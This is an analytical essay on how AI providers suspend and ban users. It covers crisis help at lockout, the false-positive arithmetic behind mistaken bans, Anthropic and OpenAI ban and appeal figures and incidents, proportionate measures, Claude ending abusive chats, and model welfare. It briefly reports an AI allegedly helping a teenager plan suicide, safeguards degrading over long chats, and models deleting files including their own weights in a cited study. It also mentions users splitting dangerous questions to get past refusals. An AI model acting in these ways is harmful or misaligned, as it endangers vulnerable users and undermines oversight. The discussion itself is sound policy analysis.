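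The provider can stop the user's phishing immediately. It can turn off email drafting, coding, file uploads and every other ordinary feature, and it should refuse any request for a method of suicide. Such a request is also a sign of an emergency, so the provider should respond with crisis information even if the request breaks its rules. It should still give him the emergency number, a helpline he can use from where he is, and a clear suggestion that he contact someone he trusts, with enough time to read and use them.

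The chatbot should then help him reach a person. It can offer a link that starts a call or text to the helpline, and keep talking to him about his safety while he decides. If he has nominated a trusted contact, the provider can begin that review. OpenAI's target for these reviews suggests that delaying a suspension by about an hour would often give a human time to look at the case. The delay would do very little harm because the phishing is already blocked. The provider should not send his chats to a helpline without his consent, even though a hospital sends a patient's records along with the patient.

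It is hard to say when the provider has done enough, because a chatbot cannot check whether the user is safe, let alone make sure that he is "protected and prevented from injuring" himself. The hospital rule on refusing treatment is a better guide. Once the provider has clearly offered help and given the user a fair chance to accept it, it may end the exchange even if he declines or stops replying. AI models that can end abusive conversations themselves should also offer help and give the user a fair chance to accept it before they do so.

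Once the suspension takes effect, his lockout screen should show the emergency number and local helplines, with links to call or text, and let him open a safety plan without logging in. The provider should also use the screen to explain how to appeal and to tell him that he was suspended for phishing, not for what he said about suicide, since he might otherwise conclude that he lost the account for asking for help. For suspended users with no sign of a crisis, a small link to the same crisis help would be enough.

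The provider should keep offering this help on the screen whenever he returns, even if the suspension becomes a ban. CMS counts a hospital's car park and pavement as hospital property, where a visible emergency can trigger the duty to give a medical screening exam. The login page is the closest equivalent for an AI service. But EMTALA does not require hospitals to look for patients elsewhere, and a provider similarly need not track down banned users to check on them.

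### How far the comparison holds

American courts would not treat a chatbot as an emergency department under EMTALA. In *Rodriguez v. American Int'l Ins. Co. of Puerto Rico*, a federal appeals court refused to apply the Act even to a rural Puerto Rican clinic that took emergencies day and night, because it had no link to a hospital. The trial court had applied the Act because the clinic was the area's main source of round-the-clock emergency care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EMTALA* (2010). Hospitals also accept the Act's duties as a condition of taking Medicare money, and AI providers have not agreed to any such condition.

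The moral argument for a provider's duty is much more modest. It depends on the provider knowing that someone may be about to die and being able to offer help with almost no effort. Medicine has a similar lesser duty. An off-campus hospital department that offers no emergency services has no EMTALA duty, but CMS still expects it to have a plan for patients who need immediate care, which can simply be to call an ambulance. An AI provider's duty to point the user to a helpline is closer to this than to an emergency department's duty to treat.

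Anyone can call a helpline without going through a chatbot, which is a good reason not to make providers build their own crisis services. It is a weaker reason to leave a helpline number off a lockout screen, because someone in crisis may not think to look for it. Seeing the number may not lead people to call. From July 2027, companies covered by California's law must report how many referral notices they issue each year, but those counts will not measure how many people called or whether calling helped.

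Some users will falsely claim to be suicidal to avoid a suspension. Emergency departments face a similar problem. FindLaw's *Nuisance or True Emergency?* describes a familiar type of patient who comes in every weekend demanding pain medicine and never has an emergency. *Safety preempted*, an article in an emergency medicine journal, considers a man who has come in 15 times in six months with vague complaints and has stalked and assaulted a doctor there. EMTALA lets staff keep the screening short when the complaint is plainly minor, and their duty ends once they find no emergency. But they still have to check each time, which can be dangerous when the patient is violent.

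AI providers can avoid most of this problem by separating the duty to give safety information from any duty to keep the account open. A fraudster who faked a crisis would then get only a helpline number and an hour of conversation about his safety, neither of which would help him with phishing. If a claim of crisis kept the whole account open, fraudsters would soon learn to make one, and the provider would have to judge who was really suicidal. A dependent user may have a good case for longer access, but it would rest on the harm of losing the service, as a doctor's duty to give notice does, rather than on the emergency duty.

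Continuing the conversation could also be dangerous if the chatbot is making the crisis worse. A wrongful-death lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped a teenager plan his suicide after he told it about four earlier attempts, Engadget reports. A user in crisis may well be in the middle of a long exchange, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" over such exchanges, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT may alert authorities when it detects suicidal thoughts in minors*.

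The provider can stop the model in these cases and still give the user the information. Anthropic's crisis banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude, so a provider could show a similar notice with the model switched off. But abrupt silence may leave the user feeling rejected, and Anthropic's protocol lists reducing isolation and making sure people feel heard among the things that help in a crisis. So the provider should normally let a limited conversation continue. But if the model has encouraged the user to self-harm or reinforced a delusion, the provider should immediately replace it with fixed text and a link for contacting a person.

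## How misuse is detected and how often bans are mistaken

A provider may ban the wrong person even if it gives them notice, a helpline number and a copy of their files. How often providers make this mistake depends on how they look for misuse and whether anyone checks the result before the account closes.

A computer security teacher preparing a class might paste malicious code into a chatbot and ask how it works. A criminal who wanted to adapt the code might type exactly the same thing.

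### From a flag to an appeal

Software will probably detect her request before any person sees it. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company uses classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or trained to recognise particular kinds of violation. Several classifiers can check the same conversation at once. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists similar tools, along with blocklists and reports from other users.

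Hash matching requires much less interpretation than using a classifier to judge what a passage means, because it compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known child abuse images. It produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). But it can't help a provider determine why a teacher wants to understand malware.

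Other flags are unrelated to what the user typed. Anthropic bans people for using Claude from countries it does not serve, and OpenAI bans people for sharing accounts improperly. A reviewer could read every conversation in such an account and might still learn nothing about whether the ban was right.

OpenAI's software keeps a record of each account's violations, sends warnings, and can end access after repeated misuse, according to the company's report for 2024 under EU law. The company wrote that the violations behind a termination "typically" resulted from manual review by trained staff. In its May 2026 policy, the company says only that staff "may" review flagged content. A person who opened the teacher's account might find months of lesson plans and see what she was doing, while a system that looked only at the flagged passage would miss them.

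OpenAI is equally cautious about promising notice. Under its policy, it "may" send the user details and reasons. In June 2026, users posted copies of a ban email in the forum thread *Codex Account Just Got Banned*, started by alexc1986. OpenAI told them that "recent activity violated our Terms and Usage Policies" and gave them an appeal button, but did not identify the activity or the rule. The teacher could not tell from such an email whether she was banned for the malware or for letting a colleague use her login.

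If a banned user appeals, a human should review her case, according to OpenAI's 2024 report. She can explain her work, but she has to guess which conversation she needs to explain.

### Why rare violations produce many wrongful bans

A detector can classify almost every account correctly and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, belong to violators. A detector that catches 90% of the violators correctly flags 90,000 accounts. If it also flags 0.1% of the other 99.9 million accounts, it makes 99,900 wrong flags, and only 47% of all its flags are correct.

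The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of accounts that really belong to violators. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of violators the detector catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With the same detector and the same 100 million accounts, different base rates give these results:

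| Accounts that belong to violators | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 5% | 4,500,000 | 95,000 | 98% |

The share of correct flags changes greatly from row to row, but the number of innocent people flagged barely changes. A provider in the last row could truthfully say that 98% of its flags were correct, and 95,000 people would still have a legitimate complaint.

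Catching more violators would help little. In the original example, even if the detector caught all 100,000 violators, only half of its flags would be correct. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 0.01% would make 90% of flags correct and reduce the number of innocent people flagged to 9,990.

Even a very accurate check can produce an error rate of 0.1%, because small errors accumulate when software checks every message. If it wrongly flags one message in a million, someone who sends a thousand messages has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged. The risk is higher for the security teacher, who asks suspicious-looking questions every term, than for someone who uses the chatbot for recipes.

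Reviewers can catch wrong flags before they lead to bans. If reviewers checked all 189,900 flags in the example, cleared 95% of the innocent users and confirmed 95% of the violators, the provider would ban 85,500 violators and 4,995 innocent people. At five minutes a case, the reviews would take about 15,800 hours, or a year's work for about eight people, which is a modest demand on a company with 100 million users.

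Real base rates are hard for outsiders to know. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. But a few large customers could account for most of that money, so the figure is a poor guide to the share of accounts that broke the rules. Violators are also unevenly spread, so when a fraud ring opens ten thousand accounts in one night, almost every flag in that batch may be right. The earlier example applies better to flags on ordinary, long-standing accounts.

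### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of accounts banned, appeals received and bans overturned. The percentages below are calculated from those totals, which are rounded.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | Anthropic, February 2025 |
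| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | Anthropic, July 2026 |

The share of appeals that led Anthropic to reverse a ban roughly tripled in early 2026. Bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, but reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. It may also have issued more bans that users can easily disprove, such as those for being in the wrong country. The company gives no breakdown by reason, so outsiders cannot tell which explanations are right.

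The totals may not all count the same thing. When Anthropic gave figures for the first two periods, it mentioned only violations of its usage policy. From January 2026, it also mentioned its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported countries. Some of the increase could come from a wider definition, though Anthropic may have just described the same definition more fully.

The 10.6% covers only bans that users appealed, so it isn't the share of all bans that were wrong. About 96.5% of the bans in early 2026 drew no appeal, and the users who didn't appeal probably differ from those who did. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban, and such accounts probably make up a large part of all banned accounts. But some innocent people don't appeal either, because they never see the email or have a free account that they can live without.

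The overturn rate also depends on how good the reviewers are. If the provider in the earlier example banned all 189,900 flagged users without checking, more than half the bans would be wrong. If 10% of the innocent users and 2% of the violators then appealed, there would be 11,790 appeals. Reviewers who judged every case correctly would overturn 85% of these bans, but if they recognised only one wrongful ban in ten, they would overturn about 8%, and the provider would look far more accurate than it was. Reviewers can also mistakenly restore an account that should have stayed closed, as OpenAI allegedly did with the man in the California stalking case.

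The number of mistaken bans in early 2026 depends almost entirely on how many of the 11 million bans that nobody appealed were wrong. If none were, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 people, or 0.4% of those it banned. If 1% were wrong, the number is about 152,000, and at 5% it is about 592,000. If they were wrong as often as the bans that users did appeal, it is about 1.2 million. These estimates assume that Anthropic's reviewers decided every appeal correctly. If reviewers wrongly rejected a tenth of the 356,000 unsuccessful appeals, the first three estimates would each rise by 35,600. The fourth would rise to about 2.2 million, because it applies the error rate among appealed bans to all the others.

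The highest estimate is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than fraudsters do. The lowest is hard to believe, because it would be right only if none of the millions who didn't appeal were innocent. Anthropic could narrow the range cheaply by drawing 1,000 bans at random, whether or not the user had appealed, and having experienced staff investigate each one from scratch. If 5% of bans were wrong, a sample of that size would usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. The company has not published an error rate of this kind.

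OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish comparable worldwide totals. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of government requests for data and of child-safety reports (126,597), but not the number of bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI does publish enforcement data for the European Union, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so these figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's ban numbers.

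Google has reversed bans in bulk without saying how many. In *Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply to users of its coding tool Antigravity announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". The bans were linked to the use of outside tools. One user said he had used only Google's own software. Another, vrbarros, in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, blamed a browser extension that only tracked usage limits. Google did not call the bans mistaken, and it may have forgiven some people who really had broken a rule, so a reversed ban was not necessarily a mistaken one.

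Online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. That is about three times Anthropic's latest rate, but it includes decisions about individual posts as well as accounts, and it raises the same doubts about who appeals and how carefully companies review appeals.

### The mistaken suspensions of 5 June 2026

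Some wrongful bans come from faults in the provider's systems, and testing a classifier's accuracy would not predict them. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI wrote on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It did not give the number of accounts or the cause.

OpenAI took most of a day to reverse the wrongful suspensions, according to the timestamped status updates in Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). It began investigating at 13:26 UTC, admitted the error at 15:19 and marked the incident as resolved at 16:09, but it was still finding more affected users at 21:19. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning, saying that it had restored the accounts and emailed their owners.

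The ban emails in alexc1986's thread appear to be part of this incident. If so, OpenAI accused customers of breaking its rules when its own systems had failed. One user in the thread posted an email in which the company admitted it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and apologised. Others said their paid Pro accounts had come back as free ones. OpenAI did not confirm those cases, but its status updates mentioned "subscription and credit impacts", which is consistent with these reports.

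Some people said that the repair had not restored their accounts. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student reported that OpenAI had banned him at 17:53 UTC on 5 June and had not answered his appeals for days. His ban came after OpenAI first called the incident resolved, so it may have been caused by the same fault or been unrelated. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked about rejected appeals. OpenAI's staff confirmed that a "known issue" had wrongly closed some accounts and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket.

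Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, made the more troubling allegation that people who appealed promptly had received a final rejection, while those who waited got their accounts back. An OpenAI employee replied that Madbaron's ban dated from the day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it manually. If accurate, this is a good answer for Madbaron's case only, and the same employee had earlier misdated the incident to July.

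But the staff confirmed that support could not reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. Under that rule, a mistaken ban may become permanent if a reviewer rejects the appeal before engineers discover the fault that caused it. A provider that discovers such a fault should reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault was active, without waiting for users to ask.

### The disputed bans of late June and November

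OpenAI confirmed much less about the complaints that followed around 25 June. Its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) acknowledged a billing error on 25 and 26 June but did not mention bans. In an undated status notice that users linked to the same days, OpenAI admitted that its abuse and fraud systems were "incorrectly rate limiting certain accounts". This was a mistaken restriction rather than a ban, because those customers could still log in, but they used up their allowance for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, too quickly.

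In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, an OpenAI employee wrote that the team was "actively investigating" the bans. One user in that thread, who had lost access on 25 June, later quoted an email in which OpenAI admitted deactivating the account incorrectly. If the quotation is genuine, at least one ban was wrongful. Two other users said that OpenAI had already approved them for cybersecurity work, which would put them in much the same position as the teacher with her malware. Neither claim establishes that there were many mistaken bans.

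Several users in *Switching subscription plans can lead to account bans* (2026) also suspected that changing plans had triggered their bans, because they had all done so before losing access. That is weak evidence without knowing how many people changed plans and kept their accounts, and one poster in the thread had not changed plans that month. Another customer said more specifically that OpenAI had mistaken a routine cancellation receipt from Google Play for a payment dispute. He quoted a support email asking him to withdraw the dispute, but said he had never filed one, which OpenAI could have checked against its payment records in minutes.

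Many of the June complaints were about the appeal process. One user said that OpenAI had rejected his appeal in under ten minutes, and cucumberEl, in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, said that every reply had been automated. A fast rejection doesn't prove that no human was involved, because some cases are simple. But the number of appeals would not be a good reason to leave out human reviewers. If Anthropic's staff spent fifteen minutes on each of its 398,000 appeals, the work would occupy about 100 people full time for six months.

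OpenAI moved these disputes into private channels. It told onect (2026), in *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25*, that a specialised team was reviewing the appeal. It eventually closed the thread about subscription changes and asked people not to start new ones. This was reasonable because staff should not discuss a customer's account in public, but it means outsiders rarely learn which complaints were justified.

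Even less is known about the bans that users reported on 7 November. By the following day, OpenAI had not announced the bans or said how many there were, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026). Its support account only directed people to the appeal process, and 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reported nothing further from the company on 9 November. OpenAI has not said that any of these bans were mistaken.

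According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), many of the closed accounts had reportedly been shared or used to resell access, which would make those bans correct under OpenAI's rules. Other users said they had only used the service normally. One user claimed to have used a Pro account for five years, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026), although ChatGPT was not yet four years old. This person may have been counting an older developer account, but nobody had checked the users' stories.

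An innocent user may be able to do little about a mistaken ban. In November, a Pro subscriber complained that OpenAI had closed their account because it suspected a link to an account it had banned earlier, and had rejected their appeal within about an hour, 凤凰网科技 reports. The subscriber denied ever having had a second account. It is hard for a user to prove that, but OpenAI presumably knows why it linked the two accounts.

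## Matching the restriction to the misuse

A provider that suspects a user of misuse has many options short of closing the account, and it can use a proportionality test to choose among them. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union use versions of this test to decide whether a government has restricted someone's rights too much, and a provider can follow the same three steps.

The provider first asks whether a measure would reduce the harm. It then asks whether a milder measure would reduce it as much. If none would, it asks whether the benefit is worth what the user loses.

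A ban can fail at any of these steps. Banning a professional fraudster achieves little if he can open a new account the same day. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids banned users from returning through another account, but honest users are the most likely to obey. Banning a novelist who asks how to make a nerve agent is unnecessary if the model can refuse. Banning a woman who shared her login with her husband would stop the sharing, but she might lose years of notes over a few dollars in unpaid fees.

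Almost any ban prevents slightly more misuse than a warning does, so a provider that took the words "as well" literally could always choose the ban. A provider can avoid this by comparing the benefit of a ban with the loss it causes. Suppose a warning would stop 95 out of 100 people who had misunderstood a rule. Banning all 100 would stop the other five too, but 95 people would lose their accounts when a warning would have been enough.

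### From refusing one answer to a permanent ban

| Measure | What the user loses | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one answer | That answer | The request is risky, but nothing else suggests misuse |
| Warning | Nothing yet | The user has probably misunderstood a rule |
| Ending one conversation | The current exchange | The user keeps pushing after several refusals |
| Usage limit or loss of a feature | Part of the service | The misuse depends on volume or on one tool |
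| Suspension pending review | All access, for hours or days | Serious harm could happen before anyone checks |
| Suspension for a fixed period | All access, until a known date | The user has ignored a clear warning |
| Ban | All access, permanently | A reviewer has confirmed grave misuse, or milder measures have failed |

A provider can refuse a request without suspecting the user of misuse. Anthropic tells users that hitting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so it would be unfair to treat a count of a user's refused requests as a record of misuse.

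How severely a provider should restrict a user depends largely on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Spam is likely but minor, so a usage limit may be enough. A question about pathogens very rarely leads to an attack, but an attack could do so much harm that even a small chance of one justifies a strong response.

Intent matters mostly because it helps predict what the user will do next. Someone who misread a rule will probably stop after a warning, while someone who planned a fraud may hide it better. Intent matters much less when the danger is immediate, since a careless amateur can release a toxin by accident.

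If a user continues the misuse after a clear warning, the provider has learned that warnings do not work on that person. Repeated flags are weaker evidence because they may all come from the same classifier mistake. A security teacher may be wrongly flagged every term, and the provider learns little more from ten such flags than from the first.

The harm from misuse is sometimes irreversible, and so is the harm from a restriction. A bank can sometimes recover a fraudulent payment, but nobody can recall an intimate image once it has spread. A provider can lift a suspension the next day, but the user may already have missed a deadline.

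The provider must also consider how strong its evidence is. Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many people when violations are rare, so a single automated flag should seldom lead to more than a refusal or a warning, unless waiting would be dangerous.

### Suspending first and reviewing afterwards

EU law requires a warning before some suspensions, but a warning gives a dangerous user more time to misuse the service. Whether to suspend immediately depends on how that risk compares with the harm of suspending an innocent user without warning.

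Let *p* be the probability that the user is dangerous, *H* the harm that an immediate suspension would prevent if they are, and *C* the harm it would do to an innocent user. Suspending does more good than harm on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If *H* and *C* are equal, the provider should be more than 50% sure that the user is dangerous before suspending them. If *H* is 999 times *C*, a probability just above 0.1% is enough.

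No provider can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why a fast review matters. At a probability of 0.1%, 999 of every 1,000 suspended users would be innocent. That may be tolerable if they get their accounts back within a day. If the review took a month and harmed them thirty times as much, the provider would need a probability of about 3% to justify suspending them.

A suspension pending review needs much less evidence than a ban. Suspending the account already stops the user from doing more harm with it. Banning the user that same day, before anyone has looked at the case, would prevent almost no further harm, and it would hurt an innocent person far more than a suspension would.

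Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case for immediate suspension. The harm to the child is severe, every new copy adds to it, and a warning would give the user a chance to destroy evidence. The evidence is also strong when an upload matches a known image. Anthropic's reports to the authorities also cover AI-generated abuse material and signs that a child may be at imminent risk.

But Anthropic's rule on child safety also covers fiction and role play that sexualise minors, which a classifier has to interpret. The model should refuse such requests at once, and a person should read the conversation before the provider bans anyone over it. New photographs need the same care, because software may flag a parent as an abuser for photographing a child's rash to show a doctor.

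With weapons that could kill thousands of people, the potential harm is even greater but the evidence is usually weaker. Anthropic has already acted on such a suspicion, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Such suspicions can be wrong, since vaccine research can involve the same organisms and methods as a weapon.

Refusing the most dangerous answers may not be enough here, because a determined user can split a project into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate chats. A suspension stops this while a specialist reviews the whole account. A biologist with a good explanation should then get access back, perhaps through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers approved users adjusted safeguards.

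Anthropic's current policy applies the same standard of evidence to suspensions and bans. The company may warn a user, or limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects "that you may have violated" the rules. In spring 2026 the wording was "if we learn that you have violated" them, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks such documents. Anthropic still uses the word "learn" on its transparency page. The new wording may just describe more candidly what the company already did, and it adds warnings to the list of measures. But suspicion is a poor standard for a ban, though it is reasonable for a suspension.

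### A researcher, a harasser and a workplace

OpenAI had some reason to worry about log4j, the researcher it banned after he studied his own television. A flaw in one Samsung set may exist in thousands of others, and the ban would have kept him from using ChatGPT to exploit it. But OpenAI could have paused help with the risky parts and asked him whose television it was. He had published his work two days before the ban, so a reviewer could have read it first. The ban would have been easier to defend if he had been breaking into other people's televisions and had ignored a warning.

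Anthropic's written rule would have favoured him, because it allows lawful security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, through which researchers can apply for fewer blocks. Checking people before they start is better than banning them halfway through a project, but it helps only if the approvals reach the staff and software that issue bans. Two of the customers who complained about OpenAI's bans in June said OpenAI had already approved them.

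The evidence against a harasser usually gets stronger with time. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for twenty insulting messages about a former colleague. The chatbot should refuse if he seems to mean a real person, but he may be writing a play or venting, so one request does not justify much more than that. If he comes back the next day with her name and says he wants to send the messages, the provider should warn him and quote the rule. If he then tries to get the same messages by calling them fiction, he has shown he understood the warning, and the provider could suspend him for a week. A ban is reasonable if he starts again after the suspension.

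A user banned for harassing a colleague can still write cruel messages himself, so the ban may not protect her, but it does stop the provider from helping him write hundreds. If he tries to make fake sexual images of her, the provider should act without first warning him, because sharing even one could do lasting damage. A threat to her safety also raises the question of whether the provider should tell anyone.

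An organisation-wide suspension affects people nobody suspects. Suppose one employee of a 40-person accounting firm uses the company's Claude workspace to write phishing emails. If the provider knows which login sent the requests, suspending that login stops the phishing just as well as suspending everyone, and the other 39 people can keep working. The provider should tell the firm's administrator, who can investigate and may know relevant facts, such as that the employee left a month ago.

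Suspending the whole firm makes sense if an intruder controls the administrator's account, if the staff all use one login, if the "firm" is a front for a fraud ring, or if the administrator ignores the provider's messages and the phishing continues. In the first two cases, the suspension should last only until the firm has secured its accounts, and the provider should let staff download their files in the meantime.

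Separating guilty users from innocent ones is harder when a developer has built a product on Claude. Anthropic's rules apply to the developer's customers, so their violations count toward the account-wide total on which Anthropic bases its warnings. An app with a million users can have more violations than one with a thousand, even if its users behave better. It is fairer to judge the developer by the rate of violations and by what it did after learning of them.

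One of Anthropic's rules can also extend a wrongful ban from a person to their employer. The company counts "providing access to a person or entity that was previously banned" as circumventing a ban. If it mistakenly bans a programmer's personal account, her employer may break the rules by giving her a login at work, probably without knowing about the ban. Anthropic should block her work login and explain why before it acts against the employer.

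### Ending a conversation to protect the model

Claude can impose one of these measures itself. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a feature that lets the model end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. Claude should use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. The user can't send new messages in that conversation, but the rest of the account still works, and they can immediately start another conversation or edit an earlier message to continue from that point.

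Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. The exception is important because people in a crisis can be abusive, much as the hospital patient with meningitis became agitated before she collapsed. It works only if Claude recognises the risk. If Claude misses the risk and ends the conversation, a user who is able and willing to start again can open a new chat, whereas a mistaken suspension would lock them out.

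The feature was part of Anthropic's research on model welfare, the possibility that an AI system has interests of its own. In October 2026 the company went further and prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the rule is for extreme cases "with no discernible purpose" and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) points out that it is unclear how Anthropic will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty.

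Ending conversations will remain the main way to enforce the rule. Anthropic has not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts, according to *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (Tech Times UK, 2026). *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) notes that the policy does not explicitly mention bans for cruelty. But the company can terminate access for violating any rule in the policy, including this one.

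The case for protecting the model rests on uncertainty about its moral status. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, calls that question "live enough to warrant caution", as SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) quotes it. In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress" when users sought harmful content. SmarterArticles also describes *The Pain Axis*, a 2026 paper by Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg, which found an internal pattern for pain in 25 other language models. The pattern responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When the researchers strengthened it, the models chose far more often to delete files, including their own weights.

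A user who has to stop being needlessly cruel also gives up very little. Similarly, many animal cruelty laws allow experiments that serve a purpose but prohibit causing needless suffering.

None of this evidence shows that a model feels anything. Models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, so they might represent pain and act on it without experiencing it. A banned user, however, certainly loses something. Prada (2026), in *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, objects that technology companies protect a product while people face harassment online. That is a fair complaint about the industry's priorities but a weak argument against this rule, because a company can protect both, and Anthropic prohibits harassing people in the same section of its policy.

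One could also defend the rule as a way to protect people, on the theory that users who practise cruelty on a chatbot will become crueller to others. A provider that wanted to ban someone for this reason would need evidence that the effect is real. It would also have to explain why tormenting an AI character in a horror story, which Anthropic allows, is any less likely to make the user crueller.

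Ending the conversation easily passes the proportionality test, because it burdens the user so little that even a small chance that the model can suffer justifies it. It may not achieve much, though, if the user opens another chat and carries on. A provider could then make the user wait an hour, and later a day, before starting a new one. A permanent ban for the model's sake alone would need much better evidence that models can suffer, as well as proof that these waiting periods had failed.

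### Bans based on location or identity

Anthropic's bans on people using Claude from unsupported countries do not depend on what they use it for. If the law forbids Anthropic to serve someone, the company has no choice. If the restriction is Anthropic's own, the company still has to show that it serves a purpose and goes no further than necessary. If a customer from London spends a week in an unsupported country, for example, Anthropic should at most block her until she returns home.

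Identity checks call for a similar approach. OpenAI may deactivate the accounts of users who do not complete a required check of their age or identity. Someone whose passport has expired may need a few weeks to get a new one, so the provider should suspend the account until the person passes the check.

In October 2026, several people said Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One paying subscriber said they lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. They lost access right after submitting a Russian passport, two days after a subscription payment. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

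Anthropic has not confirmed why it suspended these users, and its published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a ground. The passports may have triggered the suspensions, but there are other explanations. Anthropic does not ask everyone to verify their identity. If it mostly asks people whose accounts already look suspicious, many of them will lose access whatever passport they show. Some of the suspended users may also have used Claude from Russia before they moved. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by comparing suspension rates for Russian citizens and other users in the same country who went through the same check.

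If Anthropic used passports to enforce its rule on supported countries, it chose a poor test. A passport shows a person's citizenship, which often differs from their country of residence. The test would exclude a Russian citizen living in Auckland and admit an Armenian citizen living in Moscow. A visa, a local bank card or proof of address would be better evidence of residence, and asking for one would burden the user much less than a suspension.

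A warning is of little use to these users, because changing their behavior would not change their nationality. They need to know which fact the company relied on so that they can correct it. One user in Georgia shared a message saying that Anthropic's systems had found "a large number of signals" that violated its usage policy and that staff had confirmed the finding. Nobody has authenticated the message. If it is real, it is as vague as OpenAI's ban emails in June, and the user would not know whether to send a residence permit or an explanation of the chats.

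## When reliance on the AI is itself the reason to restrict

Unsafe reliance is use that breaks no rule but seems to harm the user. It mainly takes three forms. An emotionally dependent user lets the chatbot replace other people or cannot get through the day without it. A deluded user, who may believe that his neighbours are spying on him, becomes more certain when the chatbot agrees. Other users let the chatbot make medical or life decisions for them, such as whether to stop a medicine or leave a marriage.

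Time spent is a poor guide to any of these. A programmer may work with Claude for ten hours a day and be well, while someone who asks one question a week may be changing her insulin dose based on the answers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's own product. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer app between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, two of which describe dependence:

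| Level | Attachment | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but the user's self-worth does not depend on the AI | Habitual checking, or some discomfort without the AI |
| Moderate | The AI takes the place of human relationships | Distress when the AI is unavailable, and difficulty functioning |
| Severe | The user's sense of identity is bound up with the AI | The user cannot function without the AI |

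The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because it counts a "severe" rating as agreeing with a human's "moderate".

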